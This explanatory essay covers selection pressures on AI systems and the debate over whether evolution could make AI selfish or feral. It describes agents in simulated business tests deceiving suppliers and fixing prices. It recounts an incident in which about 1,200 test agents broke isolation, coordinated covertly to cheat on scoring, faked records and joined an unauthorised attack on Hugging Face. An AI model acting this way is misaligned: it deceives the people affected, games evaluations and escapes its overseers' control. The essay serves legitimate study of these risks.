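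The comparison suggests that competition alone doesn't determine whether a model lies, since the benchmark gave both models the same reason to make money. Some of the dishonesty apparently came from training. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are different releases, and Anthropic has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the business training. A model that forgets its plans and leaves its machine half empty may also have fewer opportunities to cheat. The smaller number of cartels may reflect fear of punishment rather than better values. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 seemed worried about being punished when it turned down unethical schemes, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons.

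Price-fixing probably has other causes. Sellers who meet repeatedly and can talk in private have an incentive to agree on prices, and language models are trained on a lot of text about cartels.

The improvement didn't last. Less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, Anthropic released Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to initiate price-fixing. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it anyway, though it refused to commit insurance fraud. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but Anthropic reports that it colluded more than twice as often even after allowing for this. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other simulations,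 in which the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

A later model, Opus 5, also made up competing offers and took part in price-fixing, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It then broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Cartels are often unstable because each member can gain by undercutting the others once they have raised their prices.

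Something like selection may have occurred outside these simulations, in Anthropic's choice of training methods. Developers reuse many methods from one model to the next and drop some because of how the resulting models behave. That would be a breeder scenario, with Anthropic setting the standard. Its standard included both honesty and business skill, which conflicted in this case. Anthropic dropped some training because it had made Opus 4.7 less honest, but that training had also helped the model spot scams and negotiate. When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic was already working on new training to restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

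## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

Anthropic deliberately put its agents on shared systems, but in July 2026 a much larger group formed among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and had started tens of thousands of agents in separate environments. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

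The fullest account of how the agents organised is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It traces the main message board to a single request for help. Late on 8 July, an agent asked for ideas because it had concluded that its task was impossible: the flaw it had to exploit could never produce the answer. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

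Most of these agents were looking for a general way to get a passing score on impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. They had not found such a method by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so the effort did not improve their scores.

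The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries may make the group look better organised than it was. The investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents under investigation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact anything that wasn't public. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

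### A coordinator, recruiters and volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same impossible task found the board. It had far more left of its budget, the amount of work OpenAI allowed it to do. The board's founder sent it a file of findings and handed over the research. The newcomer decided to delegate and became the group's chief coordinator.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were running the attack on Hugging Face. These percentages are rough because they combine two methods of counting assignments. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. With a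 sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Many agents had started on the same projects before the coordinator took an interest in them, so it influenced the other agents but was far from controlling them.

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator made several long-running agents recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer that the group had obtained by cheating, so volunteering seemed a small sacrifice.

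Agents sometimes put a good deal of pressure on those they were recruiting. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another replied that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. Another agent agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, even though it had a very large budget left. But the agent that had first proposed a particular kind of experiment cancelled its own trial minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit.

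No person made any of these agents a coordinator or a recruiter. The chief coordinator took on its role by itself and kept it for about two days, so it seems a good example of an unspecified role. The recruiters are a less clear case because they were following instructions, although these came from another agent. During the attack, agents specialised in what they called "lanes". Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for passwords and some coordinated, but the investigators give no figures for how long agents stayed in one lane.

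OpenAI contributed to these roles by giving agents different budgets. An agent with days of work left could benefit from planning, while one near the end of its run had little to lose. The budgets may have made agents act differently, much as the random numbers did in the server experiment. The agents also could have learned the idea of a coordinator from their training data, which contained plenty of text about human organisations.

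### Shared rules and conflicts

The agents developed a small set of commands for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to end an activity. An agent could also be the "owner" of a file or system, which meant that others should leave it alone.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It checked how the team had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied, although both were using systems without permission.

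At other times the rules had little effect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Agents overwrote each other's files despite a HOLD, and OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent had ignored repeated requests to pause. OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped because it thought its next step would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, so the habit of deferring to the board could push an agent further as well as restrain it.

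### What agents copied from each other

None of these agents reproduced. OpenAI decided how many to start, and doing well on the board did not give an agent more successors. If selection occurred during those days, it acted on the messages and methods that agents copied.

Mailboxes are the best-documented example. At first, agents posted nearly everything in one long list. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a separate place for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too cluttered. It told others how to reply there, and some did. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at somebody else's inbox and followed the "new convention" by making its own, which eventually collected 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes.

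The mailboxes varied, and agents copied them and used some far more than others. But at least two agents invented mailboxes separately, and the cluttered list gave every agent the same reason to do so. Some later mailboxes may therefore also be independent inventions, so we can't tell how many were copies by counting them.

Whether a method spread also depended on how easy it was to copy. At least three agents seem to have found a way to fake part of their records before the agent whose version spread did. One stopped running seconds after it succeeded. The other two apparently never posted ready-to-use code, whereas the later agent did. Wijk and colleagues think this may explain why the later version spread, but they caution that their reconstructed times could be wrong.

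On 13 July, after some cases of mistaken identity, agents began adding digital signatures to their messages to prove who had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. Signing outlasted the agents that introduced it, because a later group, which OpenAI had started separately, rediscovered the board and inherited the practice through it.

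But copying didn't reliably remove mistakes. The belief in the non-existent check lasted throughout, probably because agents learned nothing about their scores until their runs ended, when they could no longer tell anyone.

### Anderson's argument about ambitious groups

Selection might also act on whole groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that unauthorised groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, but describes the evidence from July as mixed. Leaving aside whether a group can have a goal of its own, the argument covers how groups form, how their goals drift and which groups survive.

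An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to seek help from others. The OpenAI agents mostly sought each other out after getting stuck, as this predicts. But they got stuck because their tasks were broken, and the founder of the board wanted only to pass one exercise. Anderson expects the link between ambition and seeking help to become stronger as models improve, because the agents that still get stuck will be those attempting the most. That seems plausible for hard tasks that can be solved, but an impossible task will also stop a very capable agent with modest aims.

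Anderson's point about drift is that if agents occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious ones will give them more reason to win others over, and so will spread. He calls this more speculative and notes that it is unclear whether such goals spread more easily once we allow for how often agents promote them. The number of agents a goal wins over is roughly

attempts to persuade × share of attempts that succeed.

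If an agent promotes an ambitious goal ten times and succeeds 10% of the time, it wins over one other agent on average. If it promotes a modest goal four times and succeeds 30% of the time, it wins over 1.2. Ambitious goals would therefore spread faster only if the extra promotion more than made up for any reluctance among other agents to adopt them.

In July, the group kept to the narrow aim of beating its test, but its means of doing so broadened. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting whatever access and information might be useful to the others. This could be an early stage of the drift that Anderson describes, although the agents still seem to have wanted the access to beat the test.

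The last part of Anderson's argument is that anything that destroys some groups will favour the most persistent and best hidden ones. His example is that OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board in the first week of July, and agents then built another. This seems to me the weakest part of his case. The agents on the new board came from runs that started after the erasure and had no old messages to read, so no group had survived. Similar agents in a similar situation formed a new group, which would have happened even if persistent groups had no advantage.

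Selection among groups requires several groups with different goals, some of which outlast the others or leave successors. The closest thing in the incident was another board that appeared about five hours before the main one and soon became much less popular. But agents on both boards wanted to cheat on the same test, so the outcome can't show whether ambition helped.

Groups could also influence later models through training. Anderson expects accounts of the incident to enter the data used to train future models, which might make those models slightly more likely to form such groups. He doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks the tendency could grow with each generation of models if incidents keep happening. People still control much of this process. By the end of July, OpenAI had stopped using the internal research model and had stopped training and running models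 derived from it, so any habits that model learned can't pass to new versions unless OpenAI decides to resume.

### Shared obstacles and training

A simpler explanation is that the group formed because its members faced the same obstacle. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A previously unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

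Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, recreated the first step of the incident with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of them couldn't finish because they lacked a key, which according to a note had gone to another agent by mistake. The agents' settings listed a shared board, and no rule forbade using it. All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 posted requests. When the settings listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, even though the board was still running. In another version, a rule forbade messaging other agents, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

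None of the 233 agents that had keys in these experiments opened the board, so no agent received any help. Being stuck can explain why agents ask for help, but not why others give it. In July, most of the agents on the board were stuck themselves, so a general method found by one would have been useful to all. That explains much of the sharing, but it hardly explains why some agents helped with another agent's task or gave up their own.

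OpenAI suspects that its training is partly responsible for this. It trains models to work in teams in which one agent starts subagents and gives them parts of a task. Agents may have carried this habit over to the board, which would explain why they so readily took orders from strangers. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, ran a rough test of the idea. They put publicly available models in a situation like the one in July, with simulated messages from other agents, and found that the models rarely asked for help. Requests became much more frequent when the researchers added a line to the prompt telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate, although this isn't the same as actually training it to do so.

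Models also differ in how often they reason about other agents. In another of these tests, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 did so in only 2% of runs, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% and often shared its findings. Slocum and colleagues expect models to pay more attention to other agents as companies do more multi-agent training, but they don't show that such training caused the difference between these two models.

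OpenAI's training can't be the complete explanation. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) lists a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where agents turned a code repository into a message board and left each other instructions. Anderson says those agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents too, though this is unconfirmed.

Ordinary instructions can also strongly affect whether agents coordinate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that shared a storage space but were not told that other agents existed. One model's agents coordinated in all 50 simulated worlds when their instructions told them to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only one of 50 without that line. So rechecking a shared workspace may be enough to start coordination, at least in some models.

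During the internal research model's training in May, an agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others began to use the same service for messages. OpenAI believes training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

This was learning, not selection, but every agent that later ran on the model started with what the model had learned. The habit could therefore reach many agents in July even though OpenAI had erased all the old messages. The habit doesn't seem to have been automatic, since the founder discovered that it could leave entries in a shared system about seven hours before it used them to ask for help.

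### Imitation and the decision to attack

Imitation may explain why so many agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, then rose quickly. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

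An analysis agent also looked at the private reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified the reasons they gave for joining. An agent could give several reasons, and the table leaves out one technical category.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
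| Shared systems or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to find something useful for passing the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But agents can influence each other without mentioning it. Many of them could have picked up the idea from the board that Hugging Face might hold clues about scoring.

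The 90% figure is also weak evidence of how a typical agent would behave. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those on it may have been unusually easy to persuade. OpenAI quotes some agents that found the board and declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

It is also hard to tell whether the agents imitated each other or responded independently to the same news. When one agent showed that the attack was possible, hundreds of others learned of the opportunity and saw their peers taking it at about the same time. An experiment in a sealed simulation could separate the two explanations by telling one group of agents only about the discovery, and telling a second group that hundreds of agents had already acted on it. If a larger share of the second group joined, imitation would be at least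 part of the explanation.

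## The argument that natural selection will make AI selfish

After the July incident, OpenAI was still able to stop using its internal research model and the models derived from it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that companies and governments will find such decisions increasingly hard to make, because competition will push them to keep and copy whichever systems perform best. He expected the systems that spread most to tend to be selfish. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that AI is more like a domesticated animal. In 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher joined the dispute in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

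Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do. An agent is selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not it intends to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is an AI that helps other AIs but not people. Hendrycks adds that an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish. By that standard, some ordinary software is already selfish, so an AI could be selfish without seeking power or resisting being switched off.

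### Variation and copying

The argument begins with Lewontin's three principles. AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different jobs and set different limits on them. One firm might tell its agents not to break the law, while another only tells them not to get caught. Traits pass from one system to the next because developers modify earlier versions, imitate competitors, and reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a new model from scratch. And people copy some systems more than others. Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

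The critics mostly accept this, but Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Lewontin's principles are only a minimum, and that processes which meet it can differ greatly. They borrow the idea of a "Darwinian space" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension is a way evolving populations differ, such as how accurately they copy, or how much success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck. Some populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating. The table shows where Boudry and Friederich would place AI.

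| Dimension | Paradigm Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Individuals inherit from a few parents | Developers also borrow from other lineages |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| Selection | Nobody chooses what survives | People choose, for their own purposes |

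They consider the last row the most important. The other differences don't necessarily make evolution weaker. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens when lineages mix, but bacteria often exchange genes between lineages and are a standard example of organisms that evolve quickly in ways people don't want. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that AI might do something similar. A language model could predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that meets that need and add it to itself.

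AI systems may also design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich expect such systems to plan their evolution with foresight, so that selection would not be blind. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, still treats this as evolution, and builds a model in which directed design replaces random mutation. The traits of later AIs would depend on how successful earlier ones were at designing and propagating descendants. Calling this evolution seems right, because planning doesn't remove competition between planners. If two AIs both design their successors carefully but one makes many more of them, its traits will still become more common.

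### Competition among firms and armies

Hendrycks expects competition to drive the selection. Suppose a company's AI has written successful advertisements for a year under close supervision. The company may stop checking its work and ask for a new campaign. Later it may give the AI a budget, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire. Competitors that refuse to do the same will lose business. The pressure could be even greater in war. Leaders who are certain to lose without autonomous weapons may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

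He also sees a trend in this direction. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They understand much less about how today's neural networks reach their answers, but companies adopted these networks because they perform better.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition favours whatever customers, regulators and courts reward, which can include safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition between providers would lower standards.

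They concede that AI differs from both technologies. It has so many uses that regulators can't list every possible failure in advance, and its designers don't fully understand how it works. But they don't think either difference gives selfish systems an advantage. Animal and plant breeders knew nothing about DNA and still got most of the traits they wanted, though with some unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties.

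The aviation example depends on passengers finding out about crashes, because customers can only reward safety they can observe. Many AI failures are harder to see than a crash. In the simulated arithmetic market, accuracy collapsed because the payment rule charged for length and ignored errors. Boudry and Friederich's reply works best where someone checks the results and can trace harm to its source. It is less reassuring about armies, which may want dangerous systems. The two acknowledge that an AI bred to kill would still be domesticated, so domestication doesn't guarantee safety.

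### Whether selection favours selfish systems

Hendrycks gives several reasons why selfish systems would spread. An AI that will break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it. Operators are less likely to switch off an AI their business depends on, and more likely to adopt one that seems useful, even if it exaggerates its usefulness. An AI with more money and influence can also do more for its owner, which leads to wider adoption.

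He then asks whether the processes that produced cooperation in nature could make AIs help people. One is reciprocity, in which animals help others that are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks expects this to fail once AIs are so capable that people have little to offer them. Another is kin selection. According to a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

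relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper.

If relatedness is zero, relatedness times benefit is also zero, however large the benefit. People and AIs share no genes or code, so kin selection does not favor AIs that help people.

But dogs aren't related to their owners either. Helpfulness spread among dogs because people fed and bred the helpful ones. As long as people control how AI is copied, they can offer an AI more copies of itself, which matter most for its fitness. Hendrycks's point about reciprocity therefore seems to assume that people have already lost this control.

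In a related criticism, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection, which includes dog breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. That process meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have also used it to produce fighting dogs.

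The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI easily meets the test. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Developers also generally try to remove signs of deceit or a desire for power before releasing a model.

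The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection doesn't depend on biology, also helps to show what his argument still needs. If fitness is relative to the population's average, the equation is

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change from parent to offspring).

Suppose half of all AI models score 0.2 on some scale of selfishness and the other half score 0.4, for an average of 0.3. The less selfish models leave 0.8 copies each and the more selfish ones leave 1.2. The covariance is then 0.02, so selection alone would raise the average to 0.32. If developers also retrain every copy, lowering its score by 0.03, the second term is −0.03 and the average falls to 0.29. For selfishness to increase, selfish models would have to leave more copies, and by a large enough margin to outweigh any retraining, but Lewontin's principles guarantee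 neither condition.

Hendrycks discusses deliberate selection against selfishness, but thinks it would often fail. Volkswagen installed software that made its cars pollute less during emissions tests than on the road, and an AI that recognises a test could similarly behave well only until the test ends. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. Even if one developer removes selfish traits, a less careful competitor may gain an advantage by leaving them in.

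Boudry and Friederich object that the argument from hidden selfishness is nearly circular, since an AI must already be selfish to have selfish aims to hide. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to grow over many generations without developers ever responding effectively. The charge of circularity seems too strong, because selfish tendencies could first arise in training and then escape detection. That would explain how these tendencies survive, but to explain why they become stronger from one generation to the next, Hendrycks still needs evidence that more selfish systems leave more copies.

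### How breeders could lose control

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that people may not keep the control that domestication requires. Their breeder scenario corresponds to domestication, and their ecosystem scenario to what Boudry and Friederich call going feral. They accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely. Boudry replied in a Quillette essay, *Why AI is not about to go feral* (May 2026), and in a short letter to PNAS that July.

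Müller and colleagues' main objection is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what gives people control over other species. Animal and plant breeders have selected traits that don't affect people's ability to control reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. An AI also wouldn't have to be smarter than people to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

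In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of his reply, Boudry gives chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have been improving them for decades, and the programs now play far better than any person, but they are no harder to control. Boudry thinks a desire to survive or dominate doesn't come with intelligence. Either someone has to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

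But chess programs are a weak test because they can only choose moves. An agent that can write code and find security flaws has many more opportunities to escape control. The agents at OpenAI used such skills against Hugging Face, apparently without any wish to survive or dominate. The incident supports both Müller and colleagues' view that more capable systems are harder to control and Boudry's view that capability doesn't by itself bring a drive for self-preservation.

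The second objection is that nobody controls copying centrally. Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it. Even if the company that made it selected for obedience, a social media platform may select for engagement, criminals for the ability to attack, and other users for versions that get past filters.

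Boudry replies that domestication has usually involved many breeders. Thousands of farmers, each making their own choices, produced medieval crop varieties. He thinks so many different preferences make AI less likely to evolve towards any single type, including a selfish one. If a company breeds an addictive chatbot, that is a human choice made for profit, much like the design of cigarettes.

The family trees of models on Hugging Face are some evidence against the first part of this reply, because many separate developers changed licences and language support in the same directions. These are traits of documentation, not behaviour, but they show that separate breeders can select for the same traits when they share an incentive. Many companies share an incentive to keep users coming back. Boudry is right that this would still be breeding rather than natural selection, but that distinction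 only helps identify who is responsible and doesn't make the product less harmful.

### Containment and resistance

Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI would select for the ability to evade control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running without permission, and 100 of them are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders, leaving about 10,000 ordinary copies and 50 hiders. The hiders' share has risen from 0.01% to about 0.5%, and it stays there if all the survivors multiply at the same rate. After a second clean-up with the same removal rates, their share is about 20%, and after a third it is about 93%.

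This calculation holds only if survivors can replicate and pass on what helped them hide. When a company deletes a model that has no other copies, nothing is left to evolve resistance. Resistance also can't evolve if new agents start from the original model, as they apparently did before a message board reappeared at OpenAI.

Boudry accepts the analogy with antibiotics and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it deliberately. But he expects an arms race without a final winner. Malware and antivirus software have competed for decades without a true catastrophe, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and domesticated AIs could help hunt down feral ones. He believes feral AI could threaten human survival only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

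Boudry's own paper with Friederich gives a reason to doubt the comparison with malware. If most computer viruses have no source of mutations, people have to write most of the improvements, and decades of experience with them may be a poor guide to software that improves by evolving. The biological examples are also less comforting than they sound, because a parasite can kill a great many hosts without wiping out the species. Boudry himself notes an exception: humans drove several large animals to extinction. He attributes this to the difference in intelligence and technology, and expects domesticated AIs to prevent such a mismatch between people and feral AI. That could work, but only if the domesticated AIs are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and remain under control.

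### The exchange in July 2026

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because human society could collapse, they want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution can cause harm too. Opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, left tens of thousands of children with stunted growth or blindness from vitamin A deficiency. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more of them. Boudry is more sympathetic to a narrower precautionary principle, accepted by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that applies only to catastrophic and irreversible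 risks. Müller and colleagues describe that kind of risk, so the two sides may be closer on precaution than their argument suggests, though they still disagree about how likely the catastrophe is.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no such failure. Over ten million tasks, the model would fail about 100 times. Boudry answers that for thousands of years dog breeders also judged only what they could see. But a mistake in breeding dogs at first affects one litter, while a company can deploy a flawed model to millions of people at once.

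The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AIs that learned to deceive in training, or evolved to, could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire abilities such as replication. Boudry thinks today's language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate deceptive characters in human text. In biology, he says, deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth's wing markings can be deceptive without the moth intending it, because markings that fool predators help the genes for them spread. Successful deception has no such effect on how many copies a language model leaves.

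That isn't true of every system. If operators copy the most profitable agents, as they did in the arithmetic market, anything that raises an agent's profit also leads to more copies of it. Deception could raise profits where customers can't check what agents tell them. Boudry counters that deception currently reduces fitness because developers retrain models that deceive. This may well be true, but only of the deception that developers detect.

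Finally, Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and research in which they exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but say the abilities could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. The copies would still need variation and somewhere to run. Variation may be easier to get, because a language model can rewrite its own prompts and code. To last for many generations, a population would have to keep finding computing power, by earning money to buy it or by stealing access.

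### The Darwin Gödel Machine as a disputed case

Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on benchmarks. Müller and colleagues describe it as one of the techniques "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Its search is open-ended, and the agents improve at programming, the skill they use to improve themselves.

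Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks. One, SWE-bench, tests whether agents can fix software bugs, and the other, Polyglot, is a set of programming challenges. An agent's scores largely determine whether it can produce modified offspring. No agent reproduces outside the system or escapes these tests, so he considers the process domesticated evolution.

He is right that the agents don't set the standard of success. They change how they solve programming problems, but they don't choose programming as the test. In Tierra, by contrast, nobody scored the programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine would move towards an ecosystem scenario if its agents began to choose their own tests, or if some persisted because they had obtained computing power elsewhere.

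But the system also illustrates Müller and colleagues' main worry. Its designers are breeding for programming ability, which an agent would need to copy itself onto other computers. And although humans control the benchmarks, the benchmarks may not measure what people care about, as with the mistaken target in Lo and Zhao's model.

### Points of agreement and tests of the rest

Everyone in this dispute agrees that it would be dangerous to let AIs copy themselves, vary and compete for resources without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich, as well as Müller and colleagues, also agree that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks accepts that people might keep control of which AIs are fittest, but thinks this is unlikely without deliberate action.

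They disagree most about how close the danger is. Hendrycks thinks ordinary competition between companies can supply the necessary selection pressure. Müller and colleagues think current research is approaching an ecosystem scenario, and their original paper asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was near. Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID had long evolved in wild animals, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say he misunderstood their point, which was that people had known how such diseases could emerge and could have regulated the risks more strictly.

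How much precaution to take is partly a question of values, but researchers could investigate much of the rest.

| Question | Observation that would help to decide it |
|---|---|
| Does competition favour selfish systems? | Whether models that deceive more, or resist shutdown more, leave more derivatives than equally capable models that don't |
| Does selection for ability weaken control? | Whether successive generations get better at evading the same safeguards, even when developers don't select for evasion |
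| Do many breeders prevent convergence? | Whether the behaviour of separate open-weight families moves in the same direction |
| Does partial containment breed resistance? | Whether descendants of agents that survive removal evade it better than descendants of agents spared at random |
| Can AI go feral? | Whether a population keeps reproducing after people stop paying for it and try to shut it down |

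Researchers could start with the first and third questions by testing how models of known ancestry behave. To study the question about containment, they would need a sealed environment and a neutral comparison in which agents are removed at random. Nobody should release agents to answer the last question, so the evidence will probably come from partial tests or an accident.

### Controlling how AI reproduces

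Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control. They propose to restrict replication, to treat variants of models as genetic material, and to change selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would be easier to enforce for new systems than for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall every copy. Those models still need computers to run on, so controlling access to computing power may be more practical than tracking down files.

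Rana and Singh try to turn these proposals into rules that an auditor could apply. They would check an AI system for five properties:

1. It can start new copies or instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, code or other components persist and can be inherited.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, benchmarks, profits or survival.
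5. It has access to an outside environment, for example through a browser or cloud services.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to record each agent's ancestry, including its prompts, memories, tools and merged models as well as its weights. They could not release an agent that acquires cloud computing or deploys itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

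Records of ancestry would also help answer some of the questions in the table, because researchers could see which traits spread. The checklist doesn't distinguish selection by a benchmark from selection by survival, which is a weakness. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least four of the five properties, even though people decide what counts as success. An auditor would therefore also need to ask who sets the standard and whether the developer can still change it.

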